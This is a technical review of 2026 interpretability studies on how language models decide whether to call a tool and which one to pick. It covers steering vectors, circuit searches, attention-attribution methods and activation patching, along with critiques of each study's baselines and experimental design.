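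The telecom conversations were harder. They contained 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and offered 16 to 43 tools, and nobody had edited the requests to create a contrast. The researchers also wrote requests with no verb telling the model what to do, such as questions beginning "Is it true that". For Qwen3-8B, they used the original vector at its original length.

| Model's decision before the change | Change | Decisions reversed | Random vector |
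|---|---|---|---|
| Call, in a telecom conversation | Subtract | 36.7% of 199 | 1.5% |
| Text reply, in a telecom conversation | Add | 70.0% of 200 | 0.0% |
| Call, after a request without a cue verb | Subtract | 93.1% of 160 | Tested only at 1.5 times the length |

In Qwen3-8B, subtraction at 1.5 times the length stopped all the calls on requests without a cue verb, while the random vector stopped 16.2%, so the effect is clearly specific to the direction. In Qwen3.5-9B, the real vector also stopped 100% of calls at that length, but the random vector stopped 73.8%, so the evidence that the effect is specific to the direction is weaker.

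The model still made most of the telecom calls after subtraction. Subtraction lowered the marker's logit by 5.55 on average, not far below the 7.48 on the coding pairs, so many of the telecom calls probably had a larger margin to begin with. The conversation history may support a call in ways that a single verb does not.

Results also varied widely between models. On τ²-Bench conversations, subtracting the vector stopped 36.7% to 97.0% of calls, and adding it replaced 7.5% to 92.0% of text replies with calls. The 7.5% was for Qwen3.5-4B, even though its vector came from telecom conversations. A vector can therefore work poorly even on prompts similar to those used to find it.

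These tests show that different requests can lead to a shared state late in the network, but not that the requests reach it in the same way. A question without an action verb might produce a call without involving any of the features that respond to "discuss" or "explore". The researchers also note this limit.

### A compact vector and a distributed circuit

A single vector at one position might suggest that a small circuit makes the decision, so the researchers searched for one with ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' automated method. They found a core of 18 components in Qwen3-8B. Copying their outputs from the execution run into the analysis run recovered 100% of the gap in score. But random sets of the same size recovered 97.7% on average, so this result provides almost no evidence that these particular components make the decision.

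A stricter test kept only selected connections active and held all the others at their values from the analysis run:

| Connections kept | Components they involve | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 229 | −0.014 |
| 10,000 | 553 | 0.284 |
| 100,000 | 1,075 | 0.809 |

The smallest of these circuits contains all 18 components of the core, yet it recovers none of the gap. The two tests probably give different results because they treat the rest of the network differently. When the researchers copy in the core's outputs, later components can respond to them. The stricter test blocks most of those responses. Even a faithfulness of 0.809 requires about nine tenths of the model's attention heads and MLPs. The vector is therefore a convenient place to intervene on a computation that involves much of the network.

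### How general is the default?

Other studies from 2026 also found that many models call tools too readily. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted 864 calls by Qwen3-1.7B on 750 easy tasks that models can mostly solve unaided. But not all models do this. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same system prompt, which allowed tools without requiring them. On a mixture of factual, arithmetic and coding questions, the call rate ranged from 7% for Qwen3-4B to 83% for a larger Qwen3 model. Whether a model calls tools by default therefore depends on the model and the prompts as well as the scaffold.

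Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tried to measure the default inside six models. In their comparison, the alternative to a call is asking the user for missing information, a different case from having only irrelevant tools. They identified one group of features associated with calling and another associated with asking, and defined m as the average activity of the first group minus that of the second. They then fitted

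P(call) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βm + β₀)))

For Qwen3.5-4B, the fitted probability of calling a tool at m = 0 was 0.894. If only the balance between the two groups mattered, β₀ would be 0 and this probability would be 0.5. All six models leaned towards calling, which Shi and colleagues describe as an intrinsic bias. The result held in 34 of 36 checks with different layers, feature counts or random seeds.

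However, m = 0 is itself a baseline. One group of features may be more active than the other on typical prompts, and then equal activity wouldn't mean equal evidence for the two choices. The steering results give the estimate some practical support. Shifting the state to cancel the offset raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 37.8% to 51.1% on prompts that need no call, but lowered it from 96.0% to 91.8% on prompts that need one. The same procedure had almost no effect on Gemma-3-4B and made Gemma-3-1B worse overall.

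### Steering directions from other contrasts

A steering direction depends on how researchers sort the prompts. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the same questions in two ways. The researchers first had each of four models answer every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for that model if any of its ten answers was wrong. They then offered a tool and recorded whether the model called it. On arithmetic, the two methods sorted 26.5% to 54.0% of questions differently, depending on the model.

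Cheng and colleagues trained one linear probe to predict whether a tool was needed and another to predict whether the model would call one. In the late layers at the last token, the two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular. Contrasting questions that need a tool with questions that don't can therefore give a very different direction from contrasting calls with text replies. The verb pairs contrast calls with text replies, because the filter selects them by what the model does, so they don't show whether the model needed the tool.

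Directions based on necessity can still change behaviour. In *ASA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) could predict almost perfectly from a middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B whether a request needed a tool, yet the model called one for only 11.5% of the requests that needed it. Adding a necessity-based direction to every run raised this to 36.5%, but also raised the rate of unnecessary calls from 14.6% to 50.0%. When they used a probe to choose whether to add the direction, subtract it or do nothing, unnecessary calls fell to 5.2% and the rate of needed calls stayed at about 35%. This is compatible with the perpendicular probes, since Cheng and colleagues found the two directions partly aligned in the middle layers of some models.

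Chen and colleagues computed their tunable direction by ranking a few thousand questions by the probability of the call marker, then subtracting the average state for the lowest-ranked questions from the average for the highest-ranked. They used no matched pairs or labels for whether a tool was needed. The two groups can also differ in topic, so the direction may include more than the decision to call. Even so, adding twice this vector raised Qwen3-4B's call rate from 7% to 82%, and the model still sent 99% of its arithmetic calls to the calculator and 90% of its coding calls to Python.

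Their experiments also show why removing a direction is different from subtracting it. When they set the state's component along the direction to zero, the call rate rose from 5% to 11% in Qwen3-4B and from 37% to 90% in Gemma-4-E4B. The component is normally negative in both models, so setting it to zero moves the state toward calling. A researcher who treated zero as neutral would wrongly conclude that the direction suppresses calls.

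*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same group, contrasted a tool call with another step of reasoning instead of a final reply. It had models label each step with a heading, such as "Reasoning" or "Code", and compared the states at those headings. Steering towards reasoning cut Mistral-7B's tool use on mathematics from 3.90 calls per question to 0.56, while accuracy fell only from 13.3% to 11.8%. On questions that needed current information, the same method lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 56% to 45%.

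## Refusing an irrelevant tool: two counterfactuals, two pathways

Whereas the verb pairs changed the request, *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the request fixed and changes the tool. In its main example, a user asks whether "Spider-Man: Miles Morales" is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store, but the only available tool checks sales in the Nintendo Switch store. The request supplies both the game title and the region that the tool takes, so the model can fill in a complete call, although the result would be about the wrong console.

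Liu and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a tool can fit a request. A tool has semantic relevance if its function serves the user's goal. It has structural alignment if each detail in the request matches exactly one of its parameters and every parameter gets a value. The Switch tool is structurally aligned but semantically irrelevant, so the model should decline to use it.

To collect many such cases, they built a dataset called SABEval. They took tools from two existing benchmarks and turned each into a template, such as one that checks game sales on a given platform. Filling in Switch, PlayStation or Xbox gives sibling tools with identical parameters but different functions. GPT-4o wrote requests for each tool, and the researchers paired each request with a sibling of the tool it was written for. With 101 templates, 10 sibling pairs per template and 5 requests per pair, the base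 set has 5,050 prompts. None of the prompts offers a suitable tool, so every call is an error.

### The failure that random tools hid

Earlier tests of whether models refuse irrelevant tools mostly paired each request with a random tool. Liu and colleagues compared random tools with sibling tools in five models. ToolACE-2.5-8B and Watt-Tool-8B are versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained further on tool use. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the most likely first token opened a tool call.

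| Model | Random tool | Sibling tool | Sibling tool with four more matching parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16 | 40.04 | 89.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04 | 34.26 | 83.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.04 | 41.86 | 90.44 |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 0.12 | 40.67 | 71.47 |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 0.00 | 10.51 | 39.98 |

An evaluation with random tools would have rated all five models as nearly perfect. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem. Qwen3-32B made a wrong call on 62.22% of prompts with one extra parameter, compared with 53.43% for Qwen3-8B. Written reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong calls from 47.2% to 30.8% on a smaller sample.

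However, the gap between random and sibling tools doesn't measure structural alignment alone, because a sibling tool is also much closer in topic to the request. Liu and colleagues therefore kept the sibling tool and edited one parameter, using the version of the dataset with one extra parameter per tool.

| Change to the wrong tool | Qwen3-8B | ToolACE-2.5-8B | Watt-Tool-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.43 | 54.73 | 18.46 |
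| Add a parameter the request doesn't fill | 46.20 | 30.12 | 2.67 |
| Remove a parameter | 26.08 | 35.52 | 8.16 |
| Replace a parameter with an unrelated one | 23.17 | 28.44 | 3.15 |

All three edits reduced wrong calls, so the parameters influence the decision. But Qwen3-8B still called the tool on 23.17% of prompts after a replacement, far more often than it called a random tool. This could be because the other parameters still matched or because the topic was still close. This experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, but testing a sibling tool with no matching parameters would.

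The large effect of an added parameter on the two Llama-based models may simply come from their system prompt, which tells them to point out when a request lacks a required parameter. The Qwen3 prompt has no such instruction, so the same edit can test different things in different models.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the models merely respond to similar wording. They moved parameter values from the request into the tool's description, so that a shoe tool with a gender parameter became a tool for male shoes. When they moved four parameters, the measured similarity between tool and request rose from 52.26 to 63.09, but Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong calls fell from 83.05% to 57.07%. Similar wording alone therefore can't explain the errors.

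Parameters are useful evidence of what a tool can do, although they mislead in the SABEval prompts. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) gave five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, several tools that could all do the job and changed one part of the metadata at a time. Changes to the parameters shifted the choice more than changes to the names or descriptions did. The models chose an email tool in only 1–10% of two-tool comparisons when its "to" parameter was renamed "recipient_id", but in 35–51% when it was renamed "receiver". When a request asked for a copy to be sent to a second person, all five models picked the only tool with a parameter for that.

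### A contrast between groups of prompts

To find the mechanism, an analyst might patch states from a PlayStation-tool prompt into a Switch-tool prompt, but the two prompts may not line up token by token because tool names and parameters can differ in length. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem with a method they call contrastive attention attribution, which doesn't copy states between prompts.

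The method works on attention weights. A weight α gives the strength with which one attention head, at one token position, draws information from another position. The importance of a weight is the fall in a score m when the researcher sets that weight to zero:

importance = m(prompt) − m(prompt with α = 0) ≈ α · ∂m/∂α

The expression on the right is attribution patching with zero as the baseline. The researchers then divide each prompt into spans, such as the tool definition, the user's request and the instruction on how to format a call. For each head and each pair of spans, they add up the importance of all the weights between the two spans and average the sum over a group of prompts. This gives the importance of one link, for example from the tool definition to the request through a particular head.

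They compute this for a group of original prompts and for a group of counterfactual ones. Within each group they set negative values to zero and divide by the value of the strongest link. Finally, they subtract:

contrast = normalised importance in the original group − normalised importance in the counterfactual group

The prompts do not need to be aligned token by token, because each prompt is compared only with itself after a weight is removed. Results are compared across the two groups only by span, and every prompt has a tool definition and a request, whatever their lengths.

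The method has two baselines, zero within each prompt and the counterfactual group between prompts. Setting an attention weight to zero is probably less disruptive than zeroing a whole component, since many weights are already close to zero. But the gradient may estimate the effect of zeroing less well. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that gradient methods that work well for swapping states between prompts work much less well for inserting zeros.

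Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) showed in *AtP* that gradients can miss the inputs to an attention calculation when the resulting weight is near its limit, because small changes to the inputs then barely move the weight. This problem matters less here because Liu and colleagues take the gradient at the weight itself, which is the remedy *AtP* proposes. They also tested their 100 strongest weights by setting them to zero, ten at a time. This checks the links that the gradient found but can't reveal any that it missed.

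The normalisation can also distort the contrast between the groups. Suppose a link has an importance of 0.6 in both groups, while the strongest link has 1.0 in the original group and 2.0 in the counterfactual group. The first link's normalised value falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so it gets a contrast of 0.3 although its importance hasn't changed. The strongest link gets 1 − 1 = 0 although its importance has doubled. The subtraction therefore removes what the groups share only if their strongest links are about equally important.

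### Where the spans come from

The pooling step comes from Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. Many automated searches add up a connection's scores over all token positions and keep or drop the connection everywhere. Haklay and colleagues identify two errors this causes. A connection that scores +100 at one position and −100 at another appears to have no effect. A connection with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

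They measured both errors for the name task in GPT-2 small. Among the top 1% of connections, a ranking that let scores cancel across positions differed by 17.1% from one that didn't, while rankings made the same way from different samples of prompts differed by only 3.9%. For the second error, the corresponding figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

Scoring each position separately solves this when all the prompts have the same layout. For prompts whose layouts differ, Haklay and colleagues introduced schemas, which divide every prompt into labelled spans in a fixed order. In the year-completion task, for example, "war" and "Black Plague" can both fill the subject span, although one is longer. The search adds up scores within each span and then averages them over prompts. On two models and three tasks, the resulting circuits reached high faithfulness with far fewer connections than circuits that ignored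 position.

The results depend on where the spans begin and end. On the year task, people divided the starting year into its first two and last two digits. A language model that designed a schema from the text alone kept all four digits together. Small circuits found with that schema were less faithful, although larger ones did better. When the researchers also told the language model which tokens most influenced the output, it split the year as people had.

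Liu and colleagues put the whole tool definition, including the name, description and all parameters, into one span. In the Switch example, we would expect "Nintendo" to count against a call and "region" to count in favour. If the same head reads both, the two effects cancel inside the span, which is the kind of cancellation Haklay and colleagues wanted to avoid. The analysis also can't show whether a link from the tool definition carries information about the tool's function or its parameters. Separate spans for the name, description and parameters would be a simple improvement, since these always come in the same order.

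Haklay and colleagues also had to choose a counterfactual. In one of their tasks, used to study gender bias, the model decides whether "she" refers to the doctor or the nurse. They could have changed the pronoun, the stereotype or both, but they expected each choice to isolate only part of the circuit. They instead used an average over all four types of prompt to recover the full circuit for resolving the pronoun. Liu and colleagues wanted to isolate the parts, so they used two counterfactuals and kept the results separate.

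### One search for refusals and one for calls

The first counterfactual replaces the wrong tool with the right one, such as the Switch tool with a PlayStation tool that has the same parameters. The second keeps the wrong tool but replaces one parameter, such as "region" with "include_dlc", which sets whether to include downloadable extras. Liu and colleagues kept only prompts where the change reversed the model's decision.

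| | Semantic analysis | Structural analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | The model declines the wrong tool | The model calls the wrong tool |
| Counterfactual | Supply the right tool | Replace one parameter |
| Decision on the counterfactual | Call | Decline |
| Score m | Refusal minus call | Call minus refusal |

The scores use log-probabilities. Each analysis used 500 sampled prompts and kept the links with the highest contrast, up to 2% of the number of attention heads, which gave 23 links in Qwen3-8B.

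In both analyses, information mostly flows from the tool definition to the request and from there to the end of the prompt. The semantic links in Qwen3-8B are concentrated at the request, which suggests the model compares the tool with the user's goal there. Many of the structural links run from the format instruction to the end of the prompt. Liu and colleagues infer that too much focus on the output format biases Qwen3 towards structural alignment.

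This second pattern is weak evidence of a mechanism that matches parameters, because the format instruction is the same for every tool. It resembles the general tendency to call a tool that *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* attributes to the format template. Also, neither of the two Llama-based models concentrates its structural links on the format instruction, and ToolACE's semantic links draw heavily on the system prompt's instruction to point out when no tool fits.

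### Scaling the links

Liu and colleagues then multiplied the attention weights in each set of links by a constant and counted wrong calls on 500 prompts built from tools not used in the search. For Qwen3-8B, the share of prompts with a wrong call changed as follows.

| Multiplier | Semantic links | Structural links |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
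| 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

Such large effects from 23 links show that the search found weights that matter, including for new tools. It is less informative that the two sets of links have opposite effects, because the semantic analysis keeps only links that favour a refusal over a call, and the structural analysis keeps only links that favour the reverse. If the gradient is accurate, strengthening the first set has to reduce calls and strengthening the second has to increase them, whatever information the links carry.

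Liu and colleagues still reduced the errors by strengthening the semantic links and weakening the structural ones, with multipliers chosen on separate tools. Across the five models and five versions of the dataset, wrong calls fell by 45.55 percentage points on average, from about 56% to 11%. Adding an instruction to point out when no tool could be used lowered them by only 11.19 points. Accuracy on ACEBench, a general test of tool use, changed by at most 4 points in either direction.

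The comparison with prompting is somewhat unfair, because the standard prompt for the two Llama-based models already contains nearly the same instruction. Repeating it lowered their wrong calls by about 0.1 percentage points on average, while adding it for the three Qwen3 models lowered theirs by 18.6 points. Scaling the links lowered wrong calls in the Qwen3 models much more, by about 53 points on average. In Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning left fewer wrong calls than scaling did, at 1.41% to 4.39% compared with 4.29% to 11.12%. A worked example of a correct refusal raised wrong calls on the base set from 30.39% to 63.71% when it included the full tool definition.

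The researchers looked for multipliers that cut wrong calls by at least 60% with no more than a 3% change in calls when the right tool was available. For Qwen3-4B, none of the 25 combinations they tried met both conditions, so they raised the 3% limit to 6%. In that model at least, the links seem to affect the general tendency to call a tool as well as the response to an irrelevant one.

### What a crossed design would need

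Liu and colleagues conclude that one pathway checks relevance, another matches parameters, and the relative strength of the two determines the decision. But their two analyses used different counterfactuals, different prompts and opposite scores, and any of these could change which links are selected.

Even if both analyses had used the same counterfactual, they would almost certainly have produced two sets of links with opposite effects, because of how the links are scored. One analysis's score is the other's with the sign reversed, and the method discards negative values, so a link that favours refusals on average can't score above zero in the structural analysis.

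The two counterfactuals use different prompts because each must change the model's decision about whether to call a tool. If the model already calls the wrong tool, it usually still makes a call when given the right one. If it already declines, replacing a parameter usually leaves it declining. This requirement also means that both analyses compare refusals with calls, so a link that merely reflects the decision, whatever caused it, could appear in either.

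One of their results suggests this. As they added matching parameters, the structural links became stronger and the semantic links weaker. The tool was equally irrelevant throughout, so links that tracked only relevance should have stayed about the same. The semantic links may instead reflect how close the model is to declining, or matching parameters may suppress the check for relevance. The same doubt applies to the finding that wrong calls have weaker semantic links and stronger structural links than refusals, because the search selected the links by comparing calls with refusals.

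A crossed design would separate these factors by making four prompts from every request:

| | All parameters match | One parameter replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Switch tool with title and region | Switch tool with title and extras |
| Right tool | PlayStation tool with title and region | PlayStation tool with title and extras |

The analyst would use the same requests in all four groups, whatever the model decided, and the same score with its negative values. Comparing the rows would show which links respond to the tool's function, and comparing the columns would show which respond to its parameters. Whether the two depend on each other is a further subtraction:

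interaction = (wrong tool, match − wrong tool, replaced) − (right tool, match − right tool, replaced)

The importance values would need a common scale, because dividing each group's values by that group's strongest link could create or hide a difference. The method allows this design because it compares averages over groups and doesn't require the decision to change on each prompt. To rule out links that only reflect the decision, the analyst could repeat the comparison among prompts with the same outcome.

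The replaced parameter would still be a problem, because a PlayStation tool without a region can't check the Canadian store. The edit therefore changes what the tool can do as well as how well its parameters match. The renaming experiment by Li and colleagues suggests a cleaner edit. Changing "to" to "recipient_id" made the models avoid the email tool without changing what the tool does.

### Several ways to decline, one foil

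Both scores need a value for "refusal", but a model can word a refusal in many ways. Liu and colleagues read the models' replies and listed the tokens that usually open a refusal: "The", "I", "None" and "It" for Qwen3, and "The" and "I" for the other two models. These tokens cover more than 98% of refusals. For each prompt, the foil is the most likely of the model's listed tokens.

They took the idea of such a list from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studies how models decline harmful requests. That study adds up the probabilities of all the tokens on the list instead of taking only the most likely one, and the two rules can disagree. If a call has a probability of 0.40, "The" 0.30 and "I" 0.25, the call beats the most likely refusal token but loses to the refusal tokens' combined 0.55. Taking the most likely token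 fits the way Liu and colleagues count wrong calls, which depends on the top token. However, only moving probability from "The" to "I" then changes the score, although the model is no more or less likely to decline.

A list that covers nearly all refusals may also include words that begin other replies. Many refusals of a tool begin with "The", but *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that "The" was also the most common first token, at 31.2%, when Llama-3.1-8B answered open-ended questions on hazardous topics without refusing. ToolACE and Watt-Tool descend from the same family of models, so a link that raises "The" may favour any reply in text, including a direct attempt to answer the question.

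Whether the model answers or declines can matter a great deal to the user. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models easy questions with and without a related tool that couldn't help. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 99.4% correctly without the tool and 23.4% with it, yet it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. In one case, it correctly named the instrument that measures wind speed when it had no tool, but when given a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. A score that compares tool calls with all text replies would count this response and the correct answer as the same outcome. Both can begin with "The", so the analyst must sort the complete replies before choosing which tokens to score in order to separate them.

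## Which tool: patching between requests on a fifteen-tool menu

When an agent calls a tool, every other tool on the menu is a possible foil. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Zekun Wu and colleagues tested every pair of tools on a fifteen-tool menu instead of choosing a single foil. The menu includes get_weather, get_news, get_stock_price, get_directions, calculate, send_email, set_alarm and book_flight.

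Each prompt lists the tools, gives the user's request and then starts the model's answer, stopping right after the quotation mark that opens the tool's name. The next token therefore has to begin a name, so that is where to measure the choice. This format also removes the decision whether to call a tool at all, which *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* isolated with verb pairs.

### Fifteen vectors and 210 contrasts

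For each tool, the researchers took two example requests, recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, and averaged the two states. They call this average a tool vector. The difference between two tool vectors is a steering direction:

direction from a to b = tool vector of b − tool vector of a

They then ran a third request for tool a, one they had not used to compute the vectors, and added 0.7 times this direction to the state at the last token in the last layer. A trial counted as a success if the model wrote b's name. Swapping a and b changes the request, so moving an alarm request to email is a different test from moving an email request to the alarm. Each of the fifteen tools can be the source and any of the other fourteen the target, which gives 15 × 14 = 210 ordered contrasts.

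In eight instruction-tuned models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering produced the target's full name in 56% to 78% of the pairs. Without steering, the models named the target in at most 1%. Most targets don't suit the request, so these figures measure control over the name and not the quality of the choice.

The 210 contrasts are far from independent. The direction from a to b is the sum of the directions from a to c and from c to b, so all 210 directions come from fifteen vectors and span at most fourteen dimensions. Each request and each target also recurs in fourteen pairs. For Gemma 3 4B, the 95% interval around its score of 56% is 49% to 63% if the pairs are treated as independent, but resampling both requests and target tools widens it to 35% to 77%. The score also depends on the choice of requests. When Wu and colleagues kept a different request out of the vectors, Gemma's successes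 fell from 119 pairs to 80.

They also tried the steering equivalent of a mean baseline, which subtracts the average of all fifteen tools' vectors from the target's and so doesn't need a source tool. With changes of equal size at the last layer, this direction switched 81 pairs in Gemma 3 4B, and the pairwise direction switched 119. The figures were 117 and 150 in Qwen 3 4B, and 98 and 123 in Llama 3.1 8B. The average contains only a fifteenth of the source's vector, so subtracting it does little to remove the tool the model was about to name. An analyst who used only this direction would therefore underestimate how easily these models can be switched from one tool to another.

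### Four names that begin with "get"

A change to the last layer at the last prompt token affects only the first token of the answer, because the model computes later tokens from the original prompt and the tokens it has already written. Suppose the user asks about the weather and the target is get_news. The direction favours "get", which the model would have written anyway, and the model then completes the name as get_weather. The change therefore can't switch the model from one "get" tool to another, for any of the twelve ordered pairs among the four "get" tools.

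The limit also affects requests for the other eleven tools. Steering one of these requests towards any "get" tool produces the same first token, and the model then completes the same name whatever the target was, so each request can reach at most one of the four. The eleven targets with unique first tokens allow 11 × 14 = 154 switches, and the "get" targets allow eleven more. This kind of steering can therefore switch at most 165 of the menu's 210 pairs, or 79%. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 14B both reached 163, or 78%, close to that maximum.

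Scoring only the first token raises the range for the eight models from 56–78% to 81–100%. An earlier abstract of the paper reported 77–100% for all twelve models and 93–100% for those with at least 4 billion parameters. The stricter score probably explains much of the drop from those figures, though the current text also uses requests that were not used to build the vectors. Giving every tool a name with its own first token had a similar effect to relaxing the score, raising full-name successes to 187 pairs in Gemma 3 4B, 188 in Qwen 3 4B and 165 in Llama 3.1 8B.

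Wu and colleagues sampled menus of up to 150 tools and tested these three models on both scores. Full-name success fell from 63–75% with 15 tools to 20–25% with 150, while first-token success stayed at 90% or above. In at least 90% of the full-name failures, the model began with the target's first word but completed another tool's name. The decline therefore comes mostly from names that share a first word, and it is weak evidence that the models find it harder to distinguish 150 tools.

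One test used a menu of real software interfaces from the ToolBench dataset, with three interfaces in each of five domains. Interfaces in the same domain shared a first token. The researchers replaced the tool-specific direction with one built only from domain averages, and it succeeded and failed on exactly the same targets in all three models. Judged by first token alone, both directions would have appeared to choose a tool, but the test gives no evidence that either did more than choose a domain.

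### Raising a name's score or changing the choice

Steering could work simply by raising the score of the target's name, which would reveal little about how a model selects a tool. Wu and colleagues therefore compared the steering direction with an output direction, which comes from the model's output weights and raises the logit of the target's first token. They also removed from the steering direction the part that raises the target's first token over the source's. The table gives the number of full-name switches out of 210. Within each layer, all changes are equal in size. Layers are numbered from 0.

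| Direction added | Gemma 3 4B, layer 20 | Gemma 3 4B, last layer | Qwen 3 4B, layer 24 | Qwen 3 4B, last layer | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | Llama 3.1 8B, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering direction | 92 | 119 | 125 | 150 | 53 | 125 |
| Steering direction without the output part | 93 | 0 | 113 | 3 | 51 | 0 |
| Output direction | 2 | 136 | 45 | 165 | 6 | 159 |
| Random direction | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

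At the last layer, the output direction does better than steering, and steering fails almost completely without its output part. In the middle layers, removing that part weakens steering only slightly. The researchers had concluded in the earlier abstract that the effect was concentrated in the output direction and that the remainder left the choice "almost untouched". The current results confirm this for the last layer but contradict it for the middle layers. The researchers chose the middle layers because the gap was largest there, but the steering direction also did better than the output direction at those layers on other requests.

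A steering direction that works in the middle layers could still work by changing how the model reads the request. If the state moves from "arithmetic" towards "alarms", later layers may pick the alarm tool as they normally would. The patching experiments have the same ambiguity, because their counterfactual prompt is always another request.

### Swapping components between two requests

In the first of these experiments, the researchers patched every attention head and MLP in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, one at a time, from a request for tool B into a request for tool A. They measured the change in the logit of A's first token and averaged the results over ten pairs of tools. In Gemma, two heads in layer 17 had the largest effects, and the strongest head had about three times the effect of the strongest MLP. In Qwen, the strongest head and the strongest MLP had about equal effects.

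This score has no foil, so it can't show which tool gained, and a patch that lowered every tool's logit equally would also count as important.

The second experiment measured the logit difference between the two tools' first tokens. It used 16 pairs of requests with equal numbers of tokens, so that the researchers could also patch the request position by position. They copied the attention or MLP output of a whole layer from one run to the other. The table shows how far this moved the logit difference towards its value for the other request, where 1 is the full distance.

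| Output copied from the other request | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, attention, all request tokens that differ | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| First layer, MLP, all request tokens that differ | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| Middle layer, attention, last prompt token | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Middle layer, MLP, last prompt token | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Last layer, MLP, last prompt token | −0.24 | −0.24 |

The highest scores are the least informative about where the model chooses a tool. Copying Qwen's first-layer outputs at all the differing tokens scores 0.99, but it nearly replaces one request with the other before the model has done much processing. Any model that uses the request to choose a tool would then switch tools. Wu and colleagues make the same point and treat the score as an upper bound.

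The score of about 0.4 is more useful because it comes from a single token position and a single layer (23 in Gemma, 24 in Qwen), late enough for the request to have influenced the last token. Attention there evidently brings in information that distinguishes the two requests. The first experiment pointed to layer 17 in Gemma, but copying that layer's whole attention output at the last token moved the logit difference by only 0.11. The different scoring methods may explain part of this, since a change that lowers both tools' logits equally counts in the first experiment but cancels in the second. The experiments also used different pairs, so the published results don't settle which layer matters more.

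The last MLP usually reduces the leading tool's advantage. It narrowed the gap between the two tools in 27 of 32 unpatched runs in Gemma and 30 of 32 in Qwen. In the run for tool B, its output lowers B. Copied into the run for tool A, that output still lowers B, which was already behind, and so widens A's lead. This makes the MLP's patching score negative, but it doesn't mean that the MLP promotes the original tool.

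### The part of the difference along the steering direction

The third experiment connects patching with steering. Let δ be the last-token state for the second request minus the last-token state for the first. Adding all of δ to the first state produces the second, so it is equivalent to an ordinary full patch at that layer. As in the one-direction patches that Wong and colleagues used on multiple-choice questions, the researchers split δ into its part along one direction, here the steering direction, and the remainder. They built the steering direction from example requests that appear in neither prompt. The table shows how far each patch moved the logit difference, as a percentage of the gap between the two requests.

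| Model and layer | All of δ | Part along the direction | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 20 | 76 | 35 | 20 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 38 | 87 | 73 | 15 |
| Qwen 3 4B, layer 24 | 70 | 52 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 68 | 42 | 27 |

Across five models, the full patch closed at least 20% of the gap at 29 of the tested layers. At those layers, the part along the steering direction had 30% to 84% of the full patch's effect, and the remainder had 17% to 49%. A random direction with the same length as the steering part never moved the gap by more than 8.8%. The steering direction and the remainder therefore each carry a substantial share of what distinguishes two requests. In Gemma 3 4B at layer 20, the two parts close 35% and 20% of the gap separately but 76% together, so later layers respond to the combination in a way that patching either part alone doesn't reveal.

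Some of the first part's advantage comes from its size, since it contains 46% to 86% of δ's length. Per unit of length, the first part still did better than the remainder at all 29 layers, but by less than 10% at two of them.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that patching along one direction can activate a pathway that is dormant in both runs. Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first differs between the prompts but has no effect on later layers, while the second could affect the output but has the same value in both prompts. If the states are (0, 0) and (2, 0), patching the second state into the first along the diagonal halfway between the axes adds (1, 1), the part of the difference that lies along that direction. The patched state is then (1, 1), and the output may change because the second coordinate has a value it had in neither run. A full patch would produce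 (2, 0) and leave the output unchanged.

Comparing a one-direction patch with a full patch can expose this problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a name-task case where patching a misleading direction inside an MLP lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the entire MLP changed it by only 8%. At the 29 layers that Wu and colleagues analysed, the one-direction patch always had a smaller effect than the full patch. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove the whole effect passes through pathways the models normally use.

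### Tool or topic

The requests "Calculate 15 * 37" and "Set alarm for 7am" call for different tools, but they also differ in topic, wording and the kind of values they contain. A state copied from one to the other carries all of these differences. If the copied state changes which tool the model picks, it may contain a choice of tool or only what the user wants, which later layers turn into a choice.

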